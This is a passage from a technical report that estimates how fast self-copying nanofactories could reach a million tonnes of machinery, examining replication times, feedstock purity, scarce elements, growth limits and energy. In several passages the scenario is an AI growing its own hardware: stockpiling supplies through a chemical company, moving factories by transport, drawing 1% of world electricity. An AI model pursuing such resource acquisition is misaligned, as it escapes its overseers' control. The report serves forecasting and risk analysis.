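The blog selenite0 published a critique of this design, and Phoenix answered in the comments in September 2004. The blogger thought the basic design could be made to work but rejected the fast duplication. He or she assumed that the factory would draw power from the existing grid and coolant from a reservoir. Phoenix replied that the coolant would instead circulate through "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass he had not calculated. For power, he pointed to solar collectors, which would become necessary once there were thousands of factories.

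The blogger replied that such equipment would slow duplication considerably. A new factory can't run without a 200-kilowatt power plant and a cooling unit that can keep the coolant ice-cold in any weather. Phoenix's figure of 9 to 12 hours covers only the box, which would probably account for only a small part of the time needed to copy a working installation.

Figures in Phoenix's paper allow a rough estimate of how much time building the power supply adds. He says that a square mile of desert receives more than 500 megawatts of sunlight on average, nights included, and that collectors could convert about half of it. One factory running continuously would need about 2,000 square metres of collector. He also says that a lightweight collector should recover the energy used to make it in "only a few days". If that means three days, the collector for one factory would weigh about 100 kilograms,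 eleven times as much as the factory, and the factory would take a little over three days to make it. Together, the factory and its collector would copy themselves in about 3.7 days, and the reference case would take roughly 16 weeks (own arithmetic).

Faster arms would hardly improve this, because the existing collectors would still need three days to gather the energy for the next set. The factories could copy themselves faster only by using outside power, or by building a source that takes less time to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The cooling plant would add more time, but nobody has published a mass for it.

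The dispute over assembly time matters less. Phoenix had allowed a few seconds to carry blocks through the whole factory, but selenite0 calculated that it would take 23 minutes, even with many cranes working in parallel. That is 13% of a three-hour cycle (own arithmetic), but longer than the entire 15-minute cycle that Merkle's most optimistic speed allows. Phoenix and selenite0 also disagreed about breakdowns. Phoenix argued that mechanical failures would be either extremely unlikely or caused by design faults that engineers could correct. Selenite0 answered that contaminated feedstock, leaks into the vacuum and loose fragments would still cause trouble, so a reliable factory must cope with errors after they occur. Phoenix may be right about a chemical bond under light strain, but his argument does not cover dirt that arrives with the feedstock.

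### How fast living things copy themselves

Living replicators are a useful comparison because people can time them. The fastest known is *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that doubles in about ten minutes. *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, takes 20 minutes in a rich medium. Larger organisms are slower, but still fast by industrial standards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that duckweeds, a family of floating plants, can double their mass in less than 48 hours, and fruit flies in less than a week under ideal conditions.

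MacAskill and Moorhouse use these examples to suggest how fast an automated industry might eventually grow. A fruit fly is a fairly complete piece of machinery, with a brain, a digestive system and specialised tools. They do not claim that the economy would grow as fast as a fruit fly population, and they note that industry faces constraints that flies don't, such as planning approval. But an industry could accept slower growth now to build infrastructure that speeds up later growth, which no species can do because evolution cannot look ahead.

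Duckweed is probably the best comparison for a self-sufficient nanofactory. It grows its own light collectors and takes in simple nutrients, and it still doubles in under two days. That is about half the 3.7 days for a factory with solar collectors, although the two numbers were derived in unrelated ways.

### The fourth-root rule

Replication time grows with size in a fairly regular way. Freitas and Merkle plotted it against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some real and some only proposed, over nearly 20 orders of magnitude. Their trend line is

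*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × *M*^(1/4)

with *t* in seconds and *M* in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times heavier than another should take ten times as long to copy itself. The usual explanation is that large organisms spend longer gathering resources and growing tissue, which they supply through branching networks such as blood vessels.

The formula gives 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and 206 days for an organism of one kilogram. At 206 days per copy, the reference case would take 17 years. Drexler's one-kilogram factory, which would copy itself in an hour, would be about 5,000 times faster than the formula predicts. Phoenix's factory would be about 700 times faster at 12 hours per copy, but Freitas's tiny replicator would be only about six times faster at 100 seconds (own arithmetic).

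The desktop designs therefore depart much further from biological experience than the microscopic ones, but that does not refute them. A kilogram of well-fed *E. coli* also doubles in 20 minutes, because it is a vast number of small replicators rather than one large organism. A nanofactory falls between the two, since its fabricators work side by side like bacteria but share plumbing, power and transport like the cells of an animal. How closely it would follow the rule depends on how much the shared systems slow its copying. The extra cycles in Phoenix's estimate and the mass of the solar collectors both slow it in this way.

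The rule is also a loose guide to machines. Freitas and Merkle say that two designs lie close to the line: a 100-tonne lunar factory proposed at NASA, which would replicate in one year, and a 443-tonne space probe, which would take 54 years. The formula gives about ten years for the factory and under fifteen for the probe (own arithmetic), so the factory is about ten times faster than the rule predicts and the probe nearly four times slower. Ordinary motors and engines follow a one-third power of mass, and Freitas and Merkle say nobody has established which law would apply to artificial replicators. They think nanotechnology-based replicators could probably outperform organisms of the same size by a factor of 10 to 100, but an assembler they designed themselves would need to be at least a thousand times faster to match biology.

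Other features of a replicator can matter more than its mass. A small LEGO robot copies itself unusually quickly for its size because it starts with ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle conclude that how long copying takes also depends on the number of parts, how raw the feedstock is and how much the replicator is controlled from outside.

### A minimum time from physical constants

In *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, the physicists Mehta and Kondev (2025) tried to derive a minimum doubling time for any replicator that, like a cell, builds itself through chemical reactions in a liquid. Bacteria and nanofactory designs do not show what that minimum is.

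They begin with how often molecules meet. In a liquid, this depends on how quickly they diffuse, and Mehta and Kondev express the maximum rate through basic constants such as Planck's constant and the masses of the electron and proton. For amino acids at the concentration found in a cell, they get about two billion encounters per second. Most encounters lead to nothing, because the molecules must first pass through a strained, high-energy arrangement. The energy needed to reach it is the activation barrier, Δ*E*, and the rate of successful reactions is

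*k* = *k*(encounter) × e^(−Δ*E*/*k*_B*θ*)

where *k*_B*θ* is the typical thermal energy, about 0.027 electronvolts at body temperature. The fastest conceivable cell is one in which every protein-making machine copies itself. Its ribosomes contain about 7,400 bonds between amino acids, so the minimum doubling time is 7,400 divided by *k*.

The minimum doubling time depends enormously on the energy barrier of the reactions involved. Mehta and Kondev treat a chemical bond as a spring, assume that a reaction stretches or compresses it by 30% to 50%, and obtain barriers between 0.4 and 1.1 electronvolts. The minimum doubling time is about 10 seconds at 0.4 electronvolts and 480 seconds at 0.5, which is close to the ten minutes that the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* takes to double. At 1 electronvolt it is 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years. Each additional tenth of an electronvolt multiplies the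 time by roughly 40 (own arithmetic).

The match at 0.5 electronvolts is therefore weak support for the theory, since a slightly different barrier would have given a very different time. A measured rate is more informative. The fastest known ribosomes add about 20 amino acids per second, so 7,400 bonds take just over six minutes (own arithmetic). *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in ten minutes, which is less than twice the time its ribosomes would need just to copy their own proteins, so it is probably near the limit for cells with that machinery.

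It is not a limit for nanofactories, because in mechanosynthesis the machine brings the molecule to the right place without waiting for diffusion, and the force of the tool can supply part of the energy needed to cross the barrier. But the formula does show how demanding the designs are. At the encounter rate Mehta and Kondev use, a million successful reactions per second would need an effective barrier of only about 0.2 electronvolts (own arithmetic), half the lowest value in their range. A designer who assumes a million placements per second is assuming that mechanical force can lower the effective barrier at least that far for every reaction on the list, since one slow reaction would delay every part that needs it.

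Mehta and Kondev also estimate how long bacteria take to double when energy is scarce. Some that live on nitrite need about 42 days, and those deep in the ocean crust need between one and a hundred years. They need most of that time to get enough energy.

### What each method leaves out

Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, made an early objection to estimates based on counting atoms and arm movements. He credits Tim May with the point that such counting is very different from designing a machine that works correctly through perhaps trillions of physical states, from raw molecules to finished assembler. A formula with only *s*, *n* and *a* omits delays from late tools, inspections, blocked channels and arms waiting for other arms to finish.

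Szabo also suspected a trade-off between speed and generality. Bacteria grow fast but depend on other organisms for their food, and he suggested that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. He expected the same trade-off at the molecular scale, where extremely fast robots would make a narrow class of products and be unable to copy themselves. Attempts to make the last 1% of the parts internally might create more missing parts than they supply. He suggested that there may be no workable small replicator made of diamond-like material, because such material offers a much narrower choice of designs than biochemistry does.

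Szabo gives no numbers, so his argument doesn't show how much slower a real system would be, but the figures from Phoenix's design give some idea. A single fabricator copies its own bulk in three hours. With spares, computers, cranes and walls, the time rises to between 9 and 12 hours, and with solar collectors to nearly four days. Each addition makes the replication time several times longer, for a total increase of about thirtyfold (own arithmetic). It would be unwise to apply that exact factor to other designs, but an estimate for two arms and a computer clearly should not be used for an entire factory.

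Biological copying times, by contrast, include every delay, because the organisms really did copy themselves, but their task was easier in some ways. *E. coli* reaches 20 minutes when its medium provides finished amino acids, and bacteria tolerate only a narrow range of temperature and acidity. A cell also makes only more of itself, while a nanofactory that is to expand an AI's hardware must be able to make computers as well, and general-purpose equipment adds mass to copy. A nanofactory may therefore not copy itself in minutes, even though cells can under good conditions.

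### A range for the reference case

One hour is a reasonable lower limit for the copying time because it is the fastest published figure for a complete desktop factory, and bacteria show that a copying time of this order is chemically possible. The shorter estimates, from 17 minutes down to two milliseconds, describe either a single microscopic device or a system whose supplies are never delayed. If each copy takes one hour, the reference case takes 30 hours, but only if the mills work as Drexler calculated and everything the factories need arrives on time.

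A week is a reasonable upper limit for a working design. It is nearly twice the 3.7 days for a factory with its own solar collectors, which leaves time for the cooling plant, inspection and repairs. Fruit fly populations can also double within a week. At that rate, the reference case takes 30 weeks. A clumsy first design could be slower, but its owners would have good reason to use it to build a better one, as in Hall's sequence.

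Between these limits, the best-supported copying times range from 12 hours to four days. Twelve hours applies while others deliver the feedstock, electricity and cooling, giving a growth term of 15 days. Four days applies when the factories must also build their own power supply, giving a growth term of 120 days (own arithmetic).

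## Materials, purity and transport

Copying times of 12 hours to four days assume that every tool always has its next molecule ready. In the reference case, the factories would take in at least half a million tonnes of material during the last doubling alone. Whether they can get it depends on which elements the factories are made of, where those elements come from, how pure the supply is and how quickly it reaches the machines.

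### Carbon from gas, air and rock

Suppose the million tonnes of machinery are solid diamond, which is pure carbon. The table shows how much of each source a factory would need for one kilogram of carbon if it wasted none. The figures are this report's own calculations, and the one for average rock uses the carbon content given by Freitas.

| Source | Intake for 1 kg of carbon | Main difficulty |
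|---|---|---|
| Acetylene | 1.1 kg | Somebody has to make it first |
| Methane, the main part of natural gas | 1.3 kg | Surplus hydrogen |
| Limestone | 8.3 kg | The carbon is already bound to oxygen |
| Average rock of the Earth's crust | 3,100 kg | Very little carbon |
| Air | 4,700 cubic metres | Very little carbon dioxide |

Natural gas is plentiful enough. The world produces roughly four trillion cubic metres a year, containing about two billion tonnes of carbon, and the reference case needs about a two-thousandth of that. But the yearly total is misleading because demand is concentrated in the last doubling. If that doubling takes four days, the factories need about 2% of world gas production during those days. If it takes 12 hours, they need 18%, and if it takes one hour, they need twice as much gas as the world produces in that hour (own arithmetic). At the fastest rates, somebody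 would have to store the gas in advance.

Real designs would also waste some of the carbon. Freitas and Merkle designed a microscopic assembler that floats in a liquid and feeds on acetylene. They estimate that it contains about 195 million carbon atoms but fewer than 9 million hydrogen atoms, whereas acetylene has equal numbers of each. The assembler combines the surplus hydrogen with some of the carbon to make octane, a component of petrol, and expels it. If all the surplus hydrogen leaves this way, it takes 43% of the carbon with it. Building a million tonnes of these assemblers would produce about 900,000 tonnes of octane (own arithmetic), which would have to be piped away.

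The atmosphere contains about 520 billion tonnes of carbon on Freitas's figures, half a million times what the reference case needs, but the carbon is very dilute. At today's concentration of about 425 parts per million, the last doubling would use all the carbon dioxide in 2,350 cubic kilometres of air. With a steady wind of ten metres per second, an air intake 100 metres high would have to be 7 kilometres long for a four-day doubling time and 54 kilometres long for a 12-hour doubling time (own arithmetic).

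Microscopic machines drifting in the air could collect carbon without an intake, because gas molecules strike them constantly. Freitas calculates that a device with a radius of one thousandth of a millimetre would take 12,300 seconds to collect the carbon it needs. His formula and listed inputs give about 12 seconds (own arithmetic), so the published figure is a thousand times too long, probably because of an error in converting litres to cubic metres. The correction makes little difference to how fast such a device could copy itself, because Freitas separately estimates that it would need 3 to 15 hours to gather enough sunlight.

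Rock is a better source of material for machines that aren't made of diamond. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust, and Freitas mentions sapphire, a compound of aluminium and oxygen, as an alternative building material. But most of the published work on tools and reactions concerns carbon, so a sapphire factory would need its own chemistry.

Waste is plentiful too. Freitas estimates that the world has about 30 billion tonnes of road asphalt and 150 million tonnes of rubber tyres. He considers these easy targets for a simple replicator because they are uniform and rich in energy. Mixed rubbish would be much harder to use, since Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to be harder to engineer the more disordered its starting materials are.

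### Elements in short supply

Most designs contain more than carbon and hydrogen. Freitas examined three published designs for molecular machine parts: a fine-motion controller, a pump for neon gas and a differential gear. He compared their composition with that of the human body, which represents living matter, and with that of the Earth's crust. For each element he calculated

slowdown = share of the element in the machine / share in the richer of the two sources

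| Element | Share of the designs by weight | Share in the richer source | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 4–7% | 61% (body) | none |
| Hydrogen | 0.6–1.4% | 10% (body) | none |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 28% (crust) | up to 2 times |
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% (body) | up to 3 times |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | 0.7% (body) | up to 13 times |
| Nitrogen | 3.6–25% | 1.3% (body) | 3 to 19 times |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.03% (crust) | up to 26 times |
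| Sulfur | 3.7–8% | 0.2% (body) | 19 to 41 times |

A machine that built copies of itself from surrounding material would therefore take up to 41 times as long to collect enough sulfur as it would if that material matched its own composition. If a 12-hour copying time became 41 times longer, the growth term of the reference case would rise from 15 days to about 20 months (own arithmetic).

This matters for foraging replicators but hardly for factories, which can use refined sulfur. The reference case would need 37,000 to 80,000 tonnes of it (own arithmetic). Freitas thinks designers could probably reduce the effect of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine by changing the composition, and the acetylene-fed assembler contains no sulfur. The factor of 41 applies to a few early designs in an unsuitable environment, so it isn't a general limit on molecular manufacturing.

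A computer may need elements that the factory building it doesn't. Today's chips have metal wiring and dopants, traces of elements such as boron that change how a material conducts electricity, but the acetylene-fed assembler can build only with carbon and hydrogen. Freitas and Merkle say that Merkle's earlier work generally left out metals and was often confined to hydrocarbons, partly because hydrocarbons are relatively easy to analyse.

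Doping the product with one boron atom for every million carbon atoms would take less than a tonne of boron for the entire reference case. If metal made up 1% of the product, the factories would need 10,000 tonnes of it (own arithmetic). Handling each additional element is harder than supplying it, because it needs a carrier molecule, a way to recognise that molecule and a set of reliable reactions for putting the atom in place. Phoenix avoids much of this difficulty by assuming mechanical computers.

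### How one missing ingredient sets the pace

A replicating system has full closure if it can supply everything it needs to copy itself. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a NASA study of automated factories on the Moon, includes assembly techniques among these needs, along with materials and parts. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the study, designers have to check whether the system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. When they find a gap, they add a machine to fill it, but that machine may create new gaps, as Szabo warned.

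Freitas and Merkle see no fundamental obstacle to full closure, because all the factories in the United States can together make more factories. They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished cars. That example is weaker because the complex did not make a copy of itself.

For manufacturing in space, several early studies estimated that a system could supply 90% to 96% of its own material. Engineers call the remaining items "vitamin parts", after the substances that an animal must eat because its body cannot make them. Suppose a fraction *v* of each kilogram of machinery has to come from outside, and suppliers deliver *S* kilograms of it per day. The stock of machinery can then grow by at most

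*S* / *v* kilograms per day

If 4% of the added mass comes from outside suppliers, and they deliver 100 tonnes a day, the factories can add no more than 2,500 tonnes a day, however fast their tools work. Adding a million tonnes would take about 400 days (own arithmetic). Conventional suppliers expand only at the pace of ordinary construction.

Stockpiling an ingredient can keep its supply from limiting growth if the ingredient stores well and little of it is needed. Each acetylene-fed assembler needs 30 atoms of silicon and 30 of tin for its tools. Freitas and Merkle would supply these in about a dozen specially made molecules per copy. A million tonnes of assemblers would need 1.5 tonnes of tin and 360 kilograms of silicon (own arithmetic), and an AI could have a chemical company make the whole supply before growth began. But if 4% of the assemblers' mass had to come from outside, the stockpile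 would be 40,000 tonnes of finished parts.

Microchips are the most familiar vitamin part. Freitas and Merkle quote an earlier objection that many tonnes of equipment are needed to make a few ounces of chips. They estimate that a chip-making machine would take about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, and reply that a molecular arm placing a million atoms per second could make its own weight in about four seconds. This is a good answer on speed, but it assumes that the arm can make a computer from the elements it handles, which is in doubt for a factory limited to carbon and hydrogen.

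### Why the feedstock has to be so clean

Mechanosynthesis uses tools so reactive that they will bond to almost anything they touch, so impurities are a more serious problem than in an ordinary chemical plant, where they merely lower the yield. Merkle writes in *Casing an assembler* that most proposals therefore use a barrier to separate a controlled interior from an outside liquid that contains both feedstock and impurities. According to *Binding and bonding to butadiyne* (2008), a blog post about one such design, the machine must never let go of its feedstock inside the barrier, because free molecules would collide at random and cause unpredictable reactions.

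The acetylene-fed assembler takes in molecules through a carbon tube 0.7 nanometres wide, set in a sliding block of diamond. In Freitas and Merkle's description, the block slides inward and a rod pushes an acetylene molecule out of the tube against a tool, which bonds to it. On the octane figures above, each copy requires about 172 million acetylene molecules. An assembler is discarded after a single error. To keep the chance of admitting a wrong molecule to 1% per copy, the intake could let in no more than one impurity in 17 billion molecules (own arithmetic). Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that the feedstock must be very pure by present standards.

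One way to keep impurities out is to choose feedstock molecules with very different shapes. *Binding sites for use in a simple assembler* (1997) proposes catching straight molecules such as acetylene in narrow tubes and flat ones in box-shaped slots. The post *Binding sites and feedstock composition* (2008) applies the same principle to a mixture of four ingredients. Neon is a single small atom, butadiyne is a straight rod, the molecule carrying the rare elements has a flat tab, and the acetone solvent is bulky. Bulky molecules can't enter a slot made for a thinner shape, and thin molecules bind only weakly in a larger slot. Hydrogen and helium could still pass through the neon site, but a little helium does no harm, and a chemical absorber can remove the hydrogen beforehand.

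For dirtier supplies, Drexler proposed sorting rotors, like the pocketed wheels that purify acetylene in his film. Each rotor is about 14 nanometres across and has a dozen pockets shaped to hold one kind of molecule. Freitas gives a rate of a million small molecules per second for each rotor. Several rotors in a row form a cascade, in which each stage purifies the output of the one before. If *r*₀ is the initial ratio of wanted to unwanted molecules and each stage improves it by a factor *F*, then after *k* stages the ratio is

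*r* = *r*₀ × *F*^*k*

Freitas takes *F* as about 10,000. Starting from one wanted molecule in a billion, five stages would leave about one impurity per 100 billion wanted molecules. If the feedstock were already 99% pure, three stages would reduce impurities to one in 100 trillion. The rotors would add almost no weight, since 13 milligrams of them could pass a kilogram of acetylene per hour through one stage (own arithmetic).

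These results hold only if every stage rejects every impurity equally well. A contaminant that closely resembles the feedstock might pass one stage after another, though designers could use a different pocket at each. Some channels in cells admit sodium while largely excluding potassium, which shows that fine molecular sorting is possible. Extracting rare ingredients would be much slower. For a substance present at a few parts per billion, Freitas says a rotor must slow from 86,000 turns per second to less than one, or its pockets will come round empty. Buying clean feedstock therefore makes more sense than filtering it out of seawater or sludge.

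### When doubling stops

Freitas and Merkle list the conditions for continuous exponential growth. The replicators need abundant material, energy and information. They must be able to get rid of their waste, must have room for themselves and their supporting equipment, and must not break down or be destroyed by something else too quickly. If any of these conditions fails, growth may slow or stop.

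Lack of room is the easiest case to calculate. Imagine square factories on flat ground that take their material from the ground beneath them and build each copy on a neighbouring plot. After a few rounds, the factories in the middle have neighbours on every side, so only those at the edge can still build. The edge lengthens much more slowly than the area grows, and the number of factories after *n* rounds follows a quadratic rule:

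*P* = *An*² + *Bn* + *C*

One published layout for squares has *A* = 2, *B* = −6 and *C* = 8. With these values, the rule matches ordinary doubling in rounds three and four and then falls behind (own arithmetic).

| Rounds | Unlimited doubling | Square factories on a surface |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 688 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 1,628 |

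One-kilogram factories would produce 1.6 tonnes of machinery in thirty rounds, instead of a million tonnes. Reaching a million tonnes would take about 23,000 rounds, or 31 years at 12 hours per round (own arithmetic).

An AI that controlled enough transport could avoid most of the delay by moving the copies to empty sites. Suppose 20 rounds of doubling produce the first million factories, and trucks or aircraft carry each one to its own site. If each then spreads over the surface around it, the total reaches a billion after about 25 more rounds. The reference case then takes about 45 rounds instead of 30, or about 22 days at 12 hours per round, not counting the deliveries (own arithmetic). Stacking the factories would also help, but stacked solar collectors would shade one another.

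Shading also limits Freitas's airborne machines. Once there are enough of them to block the sunlight over the whole Earth, adding more captures no extra energy, so their output stays constant instead of doubling. He calls this the "opacity brake". For machines with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, it would take effect at a total mass of about 1.4 billion tonnes, far beyond the reference case.

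Travel imposes a separate minimum time. If replicators start from *N* evenly spaced sites and spread at speed *v* over an area *A*, Freitas estimates that they need at least

*t* = (1/*v*) × √(*A*/*N*)

Self-copying machines drifting on the wind at ten metres per second would take about a month to cover the Earth from one site, but only six hours from 10,000 sites. In three dimensions, a population that copies itself faster than it can travel grows with the cube of time, because it can occupy only the sphere it has had time to reach. Freitas and Merkle illustrate this with self-copying space probes.

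Ecologists describe a gradual shortage with the logistic equation:

d*N*/d*t* = *R* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

*N* is the population, *R* its unhindered growth rate and *K* the carrying capacity, the largest population its surroundings can support. Under the equation, a limit well above the target causes little delay. Reaching the target of a million tonnes takes one extra doubling time if *K* is twice the target, but nearly seven if *K* is only 1% above it (own arithmetic).

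### Living things and piped supplies

Organisms often run into these limits. Plankton in the open ocean have plenty of water and carbon, but a shortage of iron often limits their growth. Cyanobacteria, which live on light and carbon dioxide, are among the least demanding organisms known, but Freitas and Merkle note that even they need phosphorus, nitrogen, sulfur and several metals. Organisms still face such shortages after billions of years of evolution, so a sceptic can reasonably conclude that an artificial replicator that gathered materials from its surroundings would do no better, and would do worse if it needed rarer elements.

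A factory with piped supplies is more like bacteria in a laboratory flask. Freitas and Merkle insist that using ready-made inputs is not "cheating", since almost every known replicator depends on them. A larger machine has less surface for each unit of its volume, and so less room for intakes. Freitas and Merkle suggest folding the intake surface like the lining of the gut. Phoenix's design repeats the same branching layout at every scale, so that feedstock reaches each small group of fabricators.

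The reply works for the interior of the factory, but the wells, purification plants and pipelines that supply it have a maximum output, unless the factories can also build more of them. If the reference case could draw on 1% of the world's natural gas, it would receive about 56,000 tonnes of carbon a day. With a 12-hour doubling time, the stock would outgrow this supply at about 28,000 tonnes, and the growth term would lengthen from 15 days to 30. With a four-day doubling time, the growth term would lengthen only from 120 days to 125. Once supply limits growth, faster copying would help little, because a million tonnes of carbon would take 18 days to arrive even if the factories could copy themselves instantly (own arithmetic).

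## Energy to build and heat to remove

A factory with plenty of feedstock still needs power, and almost all of that power turns into heat. The amount of heat depends on the build energy, the energy dissipated in making one kilogram of product. Published values range from 0.1 to 15,000 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) because they describe very different machines.

### What it costs to make a kilogram

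A convenient unit for the energy of a single atom's bonds is the zeptojoule (zJ), which is 10⁻²¹ joules. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of about 556 zJ. Each atom in diamond shares four bonds with its neighbours, so its half of each adds up to two bonds' worth, or about 1,112 zJ.

Freitas reports Drexler's usual estimate that a machine dissipates about 1,000 zJ for each atom it places, or roughly 100 MJ/kg. By this report's own arithmetic, 1,000 zJ per atom is closer to 50 MJ/kg for pure diamond, so the per-kilogram figure is accurate only to within a factor of about two. The estimate is for ordinary irreversible chemistry in a design that has no energy-saving measures. The machine loses about as much energy as the new bonds contain.

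Drexler also thought 0.1 MJ/kg possible in theory, but the machine would then have to recover nearly all of that energy. Phoenix explains that a forming bond pulls the tool and the workpiece together like a contracting spring. Stiff enough machinery could let the bond close gradually and use the pull to drive something else, but if the parts snap together, the energy becomes heat. At 0.1 MJ/kg the machine could lose only about 2 zJ per atom, half the typical thermal energy at room temperature (own arithmetic). Every reaction would have to be reliable and almost perfectly reversible. Freitas knew of no design that achieved this, and cites Merkle's remark that essentially all current proposals are quite dissipative.

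The power a small part loses to drag in a fluid rises with the square of its speed, so moving it twice as fast over the same distance takes twice the energy. Anyone who combines the lowest build energy with the shortest copying time needs to show that one machine can have both.

For his desktop factory, Phoenix estimates losses of about 2,000 zJ per atom for sending instructions to the fabricators, perhaps as much again for friction inside them, 1,000 for making bonds and 1,000 for computing. He raises the total from 6,000 to 10,000 zJ per atom, or 500 MJ/kg, to be safe. Most of this energy is used to control the machinery, and Phoenix expects that designers could reduce the largest item by using more control rods and moving them more slowly.

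The highest figure, 3,800 to 15,000 MJ/kg, is for the acetylene-fed assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed. Sound waves in the surrounding liquid power the device. If it lost only one bond energy for every bond it made, making a copy would take 0.22 nanojoules, but Freitas and Merkle calculate that it absorbs at least 14,200. They hoped later designs would use less energy. The same passage gives an energy requirement of 3.8 million MJ/kg and a price of about $100,000 per kilogram. Both are a thousand times too high for the energy and mass they give for the device, and the electricity would cost $100 to $400 per kilogram (own arithmetic).

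Bacteria do much better. Mehta and Kondev cite measured growth yields of about a ten-thousandth of a gram per joule, which is 10 MJ per kilogram of dry cell. They also estimate the figure from physical constants. Written as a build energy, their formula is

*E* = *b* × *E*(bond) / (*A* × *m*(proton))

Here *b* is the number of new bonds the cell must make per atom, *E*(bond) is the energy of one bond (about 4.5 electronvolts in their estimate), and *A* is the average atomic mass, about 13. A cell that makes its own amino acids needs about one new bond per atom, which gives 33 MJ/kg. A cell that absorbs them from its medium needs a tenth as many, which gives 3.3 MJ/kg.

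Freitas and Merkle estimate that growing *E. coli* takes 48 MJ/kg, counting all the glucose it eats, about three times its own weight. Mehta and Kondev count only the energy that reaches ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. The larger figure is the better comparison for a factory, whose energy supply must also cover losses. Plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, according to Freitas, who doubts that early nanofactories would be much more efficient than enzymes that have evolved over billions of years.

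A build energy of 100 MJ/kg is therefore a reasonable value for the reference case. It is two or three times what living things need and a fifth of what Phoenix assumed.

The feedstock may raise or lower the amount of energy a factory needs from other sources. Making diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least another 33 MJ/kg, which stays in the product, so efficient machinery cannot avoid it. Hydrocarbons reduce the need because a factory can burn their hydrogen. In an example of Drexler's that Freitas describes, this frees about 15 MJ/kg. The mills, rotors and computers use 3 MJ/kg, leaving a surplus of 12 MJ/kg. But Freitas expects that assembling the finished parts into larger structures would take about 13 MJ/kg, which would use up the surplus. In a factory that dissipates 100 MJ/kg, the hydrocarbon feedstock would supply less than a sixth of the energy.

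### Why power limits growth

Building a million tonnes of machinery at 100 MJ/kg takes about 28 terawatt-hours. The world generates that much electricity in about eight hours, at an average of roughly 3.5 terawatts (TW). But half of the energy has to be supplied during the last doubling. The table gives the average power during that doubling (own arithmetic).

| Doubling time | Power in the last doubling | Compared with world electricity |
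|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 50 TW | 14 times |
| 1 hour | 14 TW | 4 times |
| 12 hours | 1.2 TW | a third |
| 1 day | 580 GW | a sixth |
| 4 days | 145 GW | 4% |
| 1 week | 83 GW | 2.4% |

The top figure is about two and a half times the world's primary energy use of about 20 TW, which includes all the fuel used in vehicles, boilers and furnaces. No existing power supply could keep nanofactories copying themselves every 1,000 seconds until they totalled a million tonnes.

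If a project has a fixed power supply *P*, its stock of machinery can keep doubling every *T* only until it reaches

*M* = *P* × *T* / *E*

where *E* is the build energy. Beyond that mass, growth is linear. A one-gigawatt power station, for example, supports a 12-hour doubling time up to about 430 tonnes. After that it can power only 860 tonnes of new machinery a day, and the reference case takes more than three years instead of 15 days (own arithmetic).

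The next table shows how long the reference case would take if an AI instead obtained 1% of the world's electricity, about 35 gigawatts. The doubling time is again 12 hours wherever the power allows it (own arithmetic).

| Build energy | Total energy | Time to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MJ/kg (nearly reversible) | 0.03 TWh | 15 days |
| 10 MJ/kg (bacterial growth yield) | 2.8 TWh | 16 days |
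| 100 MJ/kg (Drexler's usual estimate) | 28 TWh | 45 days |
| 500 MJ/kg (Phoenix) | 140 TWh | 6 months |
| 3,800–15,000 MJ/kg (Freitas and Merkle) | 1,100–4,200 TWh | 3 to 14 years |

Energy savings matter a great deal above 100 MJ/kg but hardly at all below about 10 MJ/kg, where the factories' own production speed limits growth. An inefficient first design could still start the process, because the early doublings need so little power, but its owners would have to replace it before the stock of factories grew large.

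There would be enough fuel. Gas-fired power stations that converted half the energy of their fuel into electricity would burn about 5.6 billion cubic metres of gas to supply 28 terawatt-hours. That is nearly three times the gas the factories would need as a source of carbon, but only about 0.14% of a year's world production (own arithmetic). The difficulty is having enough power stations and transmission lines in place for the last few days.

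Nanofactories could presumably make very good generators. Foresight Institute's *More energy* puts the volume of a one-megawatt motor at one cubic millimetre, and Phoenix's electrostatic motors, which are similar in size, also run as generators. But a generator needs an energy source to turn it. Foresight Institute concludes that nanotechnology "is likely to be energy-starved for the foreseeable future" compared with what it could build.

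### Factories that build their own solar collectors

Sunlight is the obvious source for a project that cannot get enough power from the grid. The test is how long a collector needs to gather as much energy as it took to make:

payback time = *E* × *m* / (*η* × *S*)

Here *m* is the collector's mass per square metre, *η* its efficiency and *S* the average sunlight, nights included. At 20% efficiency and 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre delivers 40 watts. If the build energy is 100 MJ/kg and the collectors weigh 10 kilograms per square metre, about as much as today's glass-covered panels, the payback time is 290 days. For a film of 30 grams per square metre, it would be 21 hours (own arithmetic).

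These results assume that the factories make the entire collector at the same build energy as their own parts. They leave out mountings, cables, overnight energy storage, dust and damage. They also assume desert sunlight (Phoenix's figure for desert land works out at 193 watts per square metre), and both times would double at a site with half as much.

As with Phoenix's factory, the payback time adds directly to the copying time. If a factory copies itself in 12 hours, each doubling takes 33 hours with the 30-gram film, and the reference case takes 41 days. With collectors as heavy as today's panels, the reference case takes 24 years. Cutting the copying time to 1,000 seconds would shorten the 41 days only to 26 and would barely change the 24 years (own arithmetic).

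A self-powered factory's replication time therefore depends almost entirely on the weight of its solar collector. Phoenix's lightweight collector would have to weigh about 50 grams per square metre to pay back its energy in three days, given his build energy of 500 MJ/kg and efficiency of 50%. At 10 kilograms per square metre, it would take about 600 days (own arithmetic). He had in mind a thin lens that focuses sunlight onto a small diamond cell, so 50 grams may be achievable, particularly if the lens is a skin filled with local water. The estimated replication time of about four days assumes that the collector weighs only about 50 grams per square metre.

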